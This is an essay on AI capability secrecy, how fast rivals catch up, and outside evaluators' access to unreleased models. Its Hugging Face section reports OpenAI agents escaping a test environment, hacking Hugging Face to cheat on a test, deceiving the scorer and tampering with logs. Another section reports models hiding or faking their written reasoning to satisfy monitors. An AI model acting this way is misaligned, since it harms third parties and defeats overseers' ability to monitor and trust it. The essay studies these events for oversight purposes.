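The last row shows the shortest lag, partly because of when Raschka measured it. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because a lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. If a better one came out every 90 days, and each was 64 days behind at release, the lag would average 109 days (64 plus half of 90).

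Public tests can also understate how far behind rival developers are. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. CAISI's results, in per cent, are consistent with this.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
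| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles (public) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Building attacks from known flaws (public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All four models score close to the maximum on the science questions, so that test could hardly show a gap even if one existed. GLM-5.2 is far behind on both public hacking tests as well as the private programming test, so familiarity with the questions is only part of the explanation.

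### The lag between leading developers

Other frontier developers are the companies best placed to reconstruct a frontier developer's findings. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 153.5 on Epoch's index. Two rival models passed that score within three months, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after 23 days and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 after 79, and Meta's Muse Spark passed it after 141. Epoch's margins of error are several points wide, so the order of the closest models is uncertain.

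Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026, and AISI counted each among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. OpenAI can hardly have built GPT-5.5 in response to a model that appeared the same month. Unless information had passed between the companies earlier, both were already heading for a similar result, like the three groups that counted fission neutrons in the spring of 1939. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview at hacking puzzles and nearly matched it at programming, but Mythos Preview was clearly better at turning known flaws into attacks. Anthropic may therefore have had a real lead in one narrow ability but almost none overall.

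Release dates are a poor guide to when a company first had a capability. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days of each other that November. Companies choose these dates, and one with a finished model may hold it until a competitor releases one. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) note in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work and refinement before releasing GPT-4. Rivals that took more than a year after its release to match it were therefore about a year and a half or more behind OpenAI.

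### How rivals catch up

A rival can match a model's abilities by doing its own research, hiring people who worked on the model, following published hints, or stealing the weights or method. It can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's outputs. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that the White House stepped up accusations of improper distillation by Chinese companies in July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot published Kimi K3. Those accusations don't establish how much of Kimi K3's ability came from copying.

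Withholding a finding does little to block several of these routes. Employees who leave take their knowledge with them, and thieves can steal unpublished work. Distillation requires access to the model, so a developer that sells access leaves this route partly open even if it never describes its method.

Commey's model shows why the total lag can't reveal what silence achieved. If a rival has several independent routes, the rates at which they succeed add up:

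λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …

Suppose a rival's current routes have a combined rate of 3 a year, giving an average wait (1/λ) of four months, and publishing the method would open one more. If the new route had a rate of 0.25 a year, the average wait would fall to 12/3.25, or about 3.7 months, so withholding the method would delay the rival by about nine days. If its rate were 3 a year, the average wait would fall to two months, so withholding the method would delay the rival by two months. Both cases fit a measured lag of four months.

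The lag between a model's release and a rival's matching it is the most time that secrecy about the method can have gained since the release. If a rival matches a model after four months, secrecy has gained the developer at most four months in that ability, well short of the one or two years that Aschenbrenner hoped it would protect. This limit does not apply to the time before release, when rivals may not have known that the ability existed.

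Commey distinguishes the lag in release dates from the time a particular group needs to get a usable substitute. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, so a small organisation may be unable to use the model even after downloading it.

### Whether computing power sets the pace

Rivals might lack chips and data more than knowledge. If so, a developer could publish all its methods and lose little of its lead.

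Epoch's estimates of training computation don't fit a simple version of this idea. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, while xAI's Grok 4, released the previous July, scored 147.4. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took about 86 times as much computation to train. It labels its estimate for Grok 4 speculative, but even if the figure is ten times too high, Grok 4 still took almost nine times as much. If algorithms improved threefold a year, as Aschenbrenner assumed, the computation needed would only have roughly halved in the months between the two models. Unless xAI used its computers very inefficiently, Moonshot must have gained the rest in other ways, such as better methods or data, copying, or training aimed at the tests.

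Amazon is another awkward case. It is unlikely to be short of chips, yet Raschka finds that its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out in December 2026, almost three times Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag. Amazon may have put less effort into it.

Secrecy can only work if knowledge matters to the companies that follow, and these comparisons suggest that it matters a good deal. But they also suggest that the followers got enough of that knowledge, or found their own, even though the leaders withheld it. Computing power could still determine who reaches a new level of capability first, since the leaders can do larger training runs and more experiments.

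### The case that secrecy still works at the frontier

All these lags are between released models. Epoch points out that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, so its estimate may be too low. If a company has a much better model that it has not released, a rival can match all its released models and still be far behind.

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models able to do AI research, half thought companies would not, while a fifth thought they would. Competition was the most common reason given for keeping models internal, mentioned in 12 interviews, followed by a shortage of computing power in ten and the risk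 of spreading the abilities in six. The sample is small, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part.

A withheld model may be no more capable than a public one. TecAdmin reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to organisations it has verified, is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards on hacking and biology. In that case, the company restricts what users can do with an ability the public model already has.

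In late 2026, better evidence emerged of findings that outsiders lacked. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some newer forms of encryption. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that the company found the attack using unreleased models and that it posed no practical threat. Two days later, America's National Security Agency (NSA) said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use, but did not describe them. Eight companies then urged everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, but OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* mentions no discovery.

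It is unclear how serious the undisclosed findings are. The NSA also signed a second statement that recent advances posed no immediate and widespread threat, which Reuters, in *'Do not ignore this'* (2026), could not reconcile with the first. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* reports that rumours had spread for a week while the companies stayed silent, and that nobody had verified the proofs OpenAI and Anthropic had published that year for famous mathematical problems. Outsiders therefore have reason to doubt both the rumours and some of what the companies claim their models can do.

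Even if the findings are important, they may not stay secret for long. Every other developer learned from the warning that AI can find weaknesses in encryption, and got hints about which systems to examine. A rival may need only a comparable model and the right question to make the same discoveries. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* describes how an MIT doctoral student and a pair of University of California cryptographers each reached a proof by using the same OpenAI model in different ways. If the companies made their discoveries with models far better than any on sale, rivals will need longer than the usual few months to get one that good.

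The case for secrecy also rests on methods that nobody is known to have reproduced. A rival can match a model's score by using a different method, so R1's results do not show that DeepSeek had discovered how OpenAI trained o1. A secret method might make its owner's next model better or cheaper even after rivals have matched the current one. But outsiders can't tell whether rivals have failed to reproduce a method or have reproduced it and kept it secret too.

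### Evidence that would settle it

The most useful missing evidence is the date each company first had an ability internally. A developer could record this date without revealing the result by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its dated test report, then releasing the report later so that anyone could check that the two match. If several developers did this, researchers could measure how long rivals take to catch up from the date of discovery instead of the date of release. Lags of a few months would suggest that secrecy gives a developer little advantage over capable rivals. Lags of a year or more would show that a developer can have a large lead that isn't visible from public models, though not that secrecy caused it.

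To isolate the effect of secrecy, researchers would need to compare published methods with withheld ones of similar cost and difficulty. If rivals took about as long to reproduce both, the more likely cause of the delay would be a shortage of computing power, data or engineering skill. If rivals adopted published methods within weeks but needed many months for withheld ones, secrecy would account for more of the delay. Developers are more likely to publish methods they think rivals already have, which complicates the comparison.

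A rival's training logs and hiring dates could also show whether it started work on a capability before the leader announced it, changed direction after the announcement, or trained on the leader's outputs. Companies have little reason to share such records, so they may become public only through lawsuits or government investigations.

The encryption findings may provide an earlier test. If a developer outside the December briefings publishes the same discoveries by mid-2027, the lag for secret findings will look similar to the lag for released models. If nobody does, the result will be harder to interpret, because a rival that found a way to break encryption might well keep it secret too.

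## What outside safety researchers cannot find out for themselves

Developers usually match a competitor's released model within months, and they can test their own models in the meantime. Few outside safety researchers can afford to train a frontier model, so most have to wait for a developer to release one or tell them about it.

### How a model differs from a physical constant

Uranium behaves the same everywhere, so Soviet physicists could learn how many neutrons it released by measuring their own. A capability finding usually concerns one particular model, which normally only the developer has before release. Similarly, experts elsewhere had the skill to study the botulinum strain in California but could not get it.

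A rival with a similar model is only partly better off, because it can learn that models of roughly that strength have a certain ability but not whether its competitor's model has it. Two models with similar overall scores can differ in a single skill, as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did at turning known flaws into attacks. Models may differ more in behaviour such as deceiving a tester, which can depend on what the developer rewarded during training.

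| Question about an unreleased model | What a rival developer can do | What an outside researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Is this ability possible at all? | Train a comparable model and test it | Extrapolate from released models |
| What does the model score on a test? | Estimate from its own model's score | Extrapolate, with more room for error |
| Does the model deceive its testers? | Look for similar behaviour in its own model | Look for it in older or weaker models |
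| Has the model attacked anyone? | Check its own systems for a break-in | Wait for the victim or the developer to report it |

Suppose a developer discovers in January that a model has some ability, then releases the model in July. An outside researcher who needs two weeks to find the ability will be about six and a half months behind. Working ten times as fast would still leave the researcher about six months behind, because most of the delay depends on the release date, which the developer chooses. If the developer never releases the model, the researcher may never find out. A finding about an unreleased model is therefore partly like a subjective secret, even though it is a fact about how the model behaves.

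Nobody outside the AI companies knows how long a new frontier ability usually exists before the public hears of it. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed that the gap is typically three to nine months.

### What outsiders can work out

Outsiders with access to a model can discover things about it quickly. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, an early model that writes text. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, recalls in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that within two months several people had independently thought of having it write out its reasoning before answering. OpenAI's staff had discussed the same idea before training GPT-3. Christiano thinks the idea didn't spread further at the time partly because few people had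 access to the model, and partly because the technique didn't yet work very well.

Some outsiders also test models shortly before release, but Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that in 2026 some of them had only days to do it, where they had once had weeks. Several testers often share one connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it. This matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of every 1,000, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is:

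1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a model shows a behaviour in about one of every 1,000 runs, an outside tester who can run it 300 times has about a 26 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour, and one who can run it 3,000 times has about a 95 per cent chance. The developer can run the model as often as its computers allow.

Lawrence Chan used to work for METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He told Axios that companies give testers access voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". He thought this was why testing periods were short and access was limited. A tester in that position might hesitate to publish an embarrassing result, though Chan gave no example of this.

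Researchers without access can extrapolate from public trends. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. If that length tripled again, agents would manage tasks of about an hour and a half by early 2027. But an average trend is a poor guide to a particular ability, because leading models do well at some difficult tasks and fail at easier ones. It also can't show whether a model will try to avoid its developer's monitoring.

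Mathematics is a partial exception, because outsiders can check a proof without the model that produced it. A correct proof is good evidence that the model, or someone working with it, can solve hard problems. The proof alone doesn't show how many times the model failed or how much a person helped. For most dangerous abilities, outsiders have nothing similar to check.

### The attack on Hugging Face

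In July 2026, an outside company learned what OpenAI's unreleased models could do when they attacked it. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August.

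IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reports OpenAI's statement that two of its models had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Hugging Face could discover the break-in, but OpenAI held the records of what the models had been doing and why. METR later investigated and thought the models were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, and less trying to steal the answers. A researcher with only the released models could not have told which explanation was right.

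After the attack ended, OpenAI took a week to connect it with its own agents, so during that week it had no finding to withhold. A rule requiring developers to disclose what they know would have helped nobody until someone at OpenAI discovered the connection.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had argued that testing a model just before release comes too late for some risks. While the model is still inside the company, someone might steal it, employees might misuse it, or it might pursue goals its developer never intended. METR recommended testing for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, so earlier tests would also need better containment.

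### Anonymous accounts of unreleased models

Employees are another source of information about unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released. More than two dozen unnamed sources described a debate inside the companies over what to do with these models. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

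The sources said the most advanced models were difficult, and perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. According to Mills, some internal models hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them.

The article's more than two dozen sources are good evidence that many employees were worried and that the companies were debating whether to release these models, but weaker evidence of how the models behaved. Several people may have been repeating what they heard at the same meeting, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. The article doesn't report how often models hid their reasoning, so an outsider can't tell whether this happened in one test in ten or one in 100,000. It also doesn't name the models or describe the tests.

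The companies did not dispute the main claims in their replies. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. IBTimes UK reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. Testimony would let someone ask the employees what they had seen firsthand, but without test results it would still be hard to judge how dangerous the models were.

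### What OpenAI published about its pretraining

Two days before that article appeared, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the company's internal scores for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, frontier developers usually treat such figures as trade secrets.

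A model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. Before each token, it gives every possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity measures how much probability it gave, on average, to the tokens that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens, and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token that actually appeared. Perplexity is e^L. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one half every time, L is about 0.69 and the perplexity is 2, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

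OpenAI tested its models on part of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The table converts each score, L, into the typical probability the model gave the correct token (e^(−L), a geometric average), assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
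| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | More than 45% | Major new abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further large advances, of unknown kinds |

OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved math problems for more than a year. When it switched to a model that scored about 0.76, solutions began appearing one after another in an internal message thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with safety research too, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

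He therefore proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as finding a successor to the systems that read a model's written reasoning. The proposal is still an outline. The business news site PYMNTS points out that it sets no first limit and no date. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters found that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it.

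### What the scores gave away

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought agreeing on safety measures was urgent enough to justify publishing them.

Most rivals can't compare their models directly with OpenAI's because they don't have the code on which OpenAI tested its models. Microsoft has that code, and its models divide text into the same tokens as OpenAI's. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, published a score of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. Suleyman said this was close to the score of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

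Other rivals may have learned more from the shape of the graph. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores were about the same for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved rapidly. The graph shows a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. A rival that had stopped expecting much from pretraining now has evidence that OpenAI found a way to improve it, even though the essay does not describe the method.

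OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration in 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, though AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. That contribution matters a great deal to outside researchers, but they can't tell from the graph how large it was.

### What the scores cannot show

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a shared measure, and they would limit its use to outside researchers as much as to developers.

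Developers train and test their models on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Models also divide text into tokens differently, which makes scores per token harder to compare. For example, one model might divide a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and score 0.80 per token, for a total of 200, while another divides it into 200 tokens and scores 0.96, for a total of 192. Lower scores are better, so the second model predicts the whole file better despite its worse score per token. Suleyman suggested measuring prediction per byte, which would correct for the differences in how models divide text, but developers would still need a common set of test data.

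Perplexity also does not measure ability at any particular task. Pachocki admits that nobody could have been sure in advance which abilities would appear at which scores. A developer could therefore publish every score, and outsiders still could not tell whether its next model will be able to break into a bank's computer systems.

Perplexity does not capture advances made after pretraining. Models became much more capable when developers taught them to reason in writing, but this does not lower their perplexity, so GPT-5.2 could score about the same as GPT-4 despite being far more useful. A limit based on perplexity alone would not have restrained most of OpenAI's progress between those two models.

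Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model could not reach zero. If the lowest possible score were 0.60, an improvement from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove 20 per cent of the avoidable error, and one from 0.70 to 0.66 would remove 40 per cent. If it were 0.50, those shares would be about 13 and 20 per cent. A small change in the score could therefore mean a much larger advance than people expect, especially when the score is already close to the lowest possible.

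Google DeepMind researchers cited by PYMNTS say that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. A model can give high probabilities to most of a text and still get the important part wrong.

Outside researchers cannot check the scores. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might come from how OpenAI made the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data. Researchers could settle the question by repeating the measurement, but they would need both the models and the private code.

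Researchers still mostly welcomed the essay. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and hoped other companies would publish theirs. A colleague, writing in a personal capacity, thought it was much better than limiting computing power alone, because developers are also learning to use their computers more efficiently. Mowshowitz suggested that trends within one company's models would be useful even if nobody could compare companies.

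He called on Anthropic to publish its scores too, but thought American securities law might prevent it for now. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, and until 14 December it was in a "quiet period", when companies restrict what they say to investors. If it published an important figure that it had left out of its share prospectus, investors might sue. That reason for withholding the scores would have nothing to do with safety or rivals, but it can explain only a few weeks of delay.

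### The case for telling outsiders

Christiano argued in 2023 that sharing information about what AI models can do reduces the risk from powerful AI, even if it speeds up AI development. He wanted researchers to share tests, their results, and descriptions of what models do well and badly. He was writing at the request of ARC Evals, which later became METR, but spoke only for himself.

He argues mainly that underestimating a model is dangerous. A developer that doesn't realise what its model can do will spend too little on protecting it from theft, and may wrongly believe that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond to evidence of dangerous abilities. He thought that better understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent", and made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

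He argued that this downside is small because the people working hardest to advance AI already have a good sense of what models can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else. He also said that progress depends on chips, money and trained staff, which test results do not provide, and that some early progress only brings forward improvements people would have made later.

For AI agents, he guessed that speeding up progress by one day now would give back about half a day later. He also thought a day of preparation might be worth at least twice as much once AI systems are very powerful. If it is worth exactly twice as much, the net effect is:

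−1 + (0.5 × 2) = 0

Christiano was sympathetic to estimates that anywhere from 0 to 0.9 of a day would be given back. The result would be a loss of 1 at the low end and a gain of 0.8 at the high end, so his figures don't establish whether faster progress on agents would be good or bad. He also noted that the days given back must average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding up everything by a day brings powerful AI a day closer. His case for sharing therefore depends mainly on how much outsiders would gain from understanding the models, which nobody has measured.

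Part of his argument has weakened since 2023. He welcomed better agents partly because people could follow their reasoning step by step. If Mills's sources are right that advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning, that advantage is disappearing. But this strengthens his case for sharing information, because anyone who relies on reading a model's reasoning needs to know when that reasoning can no longer be trusted.

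Kokotajlo's essay for the AI Futures Project is about a more extreme situation, in which a company secretly builds AI that matches the best people at every intellectual task. He predicts that only a few dozen people would be responsible for making sure the system was safe. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. He thinks they would most likely end up trusting a system that was pursuing the wrong goals.

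He used to think that openness would make companies race harder, but came to believe they will race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out through spying. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which hid its work from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union.

Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish the scores of their best internal models and the argument for why those models are safe, and that they let at least 10,000 outside researchers study the models under close monitoring while keeping the weights secret. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into examining the models. However, some of those researchers would duplicate each other's work. The same small group would still make the decisions, he concedes, so outside scrutiny would help only if it changed what that group did.

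### The developers' reasons for withholding

Keeping rivals from learning where they stand is a real reason for secrecy, as Pachocki acknowledged. Kokotajlo's answer works better for a government with spies than for another American company, which may have only rumours to go on. A company that learns it is far behind might cut its safety testing to catch up, or might decide it can't win and slow down. Rivals may gain more from learning that an ability exists than from seeing an exact score, but defenders also need that information most. A developer could reduce the problem by reporting broad levels of ability promptly and exact scores a few months later, when its closest rivals would probably have similar models.

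Developers can also argue that revealing a model's dangerous ability shows criminals what to look for, though an unreleased model's score is of little use to criminals who can't steal the model. METR accepts that hiding a model's existence or abilities gives some protection, since thieves are less likely to look for something they haven't heard of. It compares disclosing a dangerous ability to reporting a software flaw, which researchers do not always announce immediately. The comparison supports delaying the details while the developer improves its security, but it is a weaker argument for never telling the public, who may need the information to protect themselves. For example, METR points out that people who know AI can produce realistic photographs can be more suspicious of the photographs they see.

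Another concern is that publishing a test will spoil it. If the questions end up in a later model's training data, the model may score well without having the ability being tested, and replacing the questions can be expensive. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds tests, told Axios that a hacking test based on unpublished software flaws would mean buying them for $50,000 to $100,000 each, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. This is a good reason to keep most of the questions private, but it doesn't apply to the scores. The developer could also publish questions it no longer uses, so that outsiders could at least judge whether the test was sensible.

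Early results can mislead because the model may change during further training or testers may not yet have found the best way to use it. A developer that published every preliminary result would have to correct many of them, and some people would remember only the first version. But a company that is confident enough in a result to let thousands of employees use the model can hardly argue that the result is too uncertain to show anyone else. It could publish the result as provisional, with the date and test conditions. Keeping an unreliable result secret also makes it less likely that anyone will find the mistake, as happened with the botulinum toxin.

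## Showing findings to selected outsiders

A developer that won't publish a finding can still show it to a few people under agreed limits, an arrangement called conditional access. Gregory Breit's committee used a form of it in 1940 by sending withheld papers on fission to a few researchers. The American biosecurity board wanted a similar arrangement for the bird flu papers, but export law hindered this.

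In Breit's scheme, other physicists decided who saw a paper. In AI, the company that holds the finding usually chooses the outsiders, decides what they may see and reads their report before the public does.

### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, state that they worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had only two days at first, and OpenAI later invited them back twice. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over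 copyright.)

Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigators' report, writes that within four hours the agents found a universal way to cheat on the hacking test. They then worked together for days to trick the program that scored them, and tried to tamper with its logs. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, though they were supposed to be working separately.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI restricted the researchers to the week of the attack, although the episode lasted two months. Greenblatt also gives 7 to 13 July as the period OpenAI defined as in scope, but the version of the report on Redwood's website, by Wijk and colleagues, gives 26 June to 13 July. Even the longer period leaves out most of the two months. OpenAI's own report covered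 the full two months, but in less depth.

Three people working eight-hour days for six days would have about seven minutes to examine each of the 1,200 agents. The researchers therefore had AI agents do much of the reading, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Wijk told reporters that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and was often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. The models doing the analysis were similar to the ones that had carried out the attack, so they may have been poor at noticing what was wrong with it.

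The published report begins with a statement that OpenAI removed no information important to the conclusions, except where noted. Readers can therefore learn whether the investigators thought the removed material mattered, even though they can't see it themselves. The statement doesn't cover records that the investigators never saw.

METR has since proposed a much fuller kind of investigation, led or reviewed by independent researchers. The Decoder reports that investigators would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the cause. METR thinks this could take weeks or months, and proposes a narrower first investigation to give the public the basic facts sooner.

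### Reviews of risk reports

Some developers publish risk reports explaining why they think a model's dangers are acceptably low, but remove sensitive passages from the public version. An outside reviewer who sees the missing passages can check whether they change the argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions that, for an earlier review, Anthropic showed METR five passages missing from the public version of a report. Anthropic also shared a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

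A reviewer with this kind of access can contradict the developer in public. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that Anthropic's argument did not cover the possibility that AI could speed up AI research a great deal before automating it completely.

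METR published its original review alongside one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what the criticism had changed. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but for reasons that had emerged since the model's release. It had tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any important field. If Anthropic had never released the model, the lack of public reports would not have been evidence of low risk, and METR would have had to rely more heavily on evidence it considered inadequate.

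METR also compared companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR again said that the companies had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

The case for conditional access is clearest when an outsider tests a safeguard. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers also found ways around unreleased versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety filters, which the companies then strengthened. The outsiders found problems the developers had missed, but publishing the details immediately would have helped anyone trying to get past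 the same safeguards.

### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access". An embedded evaluator works inside a developer and can follow a model while the company is still training and using it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model.

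Anthropic's programme started first. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not publish everything itself because some of the information might help malicious people and some, such as training details, was commercially sensitive.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations.

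| Assessor | What it will study | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |
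| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly informs OpenAI's own researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, depending on the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo did not give a start date.

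Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that it has not occurred during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. An evaluator can publish that a claim like these is false without explaining how the company trained the model. But an evaluator who checks only an agreed list of claims may miss a danger that nobody thought to include. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the agreement, warned that these evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

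OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and its team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

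OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of the choice of assessors and was glad that OpenAI had created the programme without being forced to, but he still considered it a retreat from Altman's pledge.

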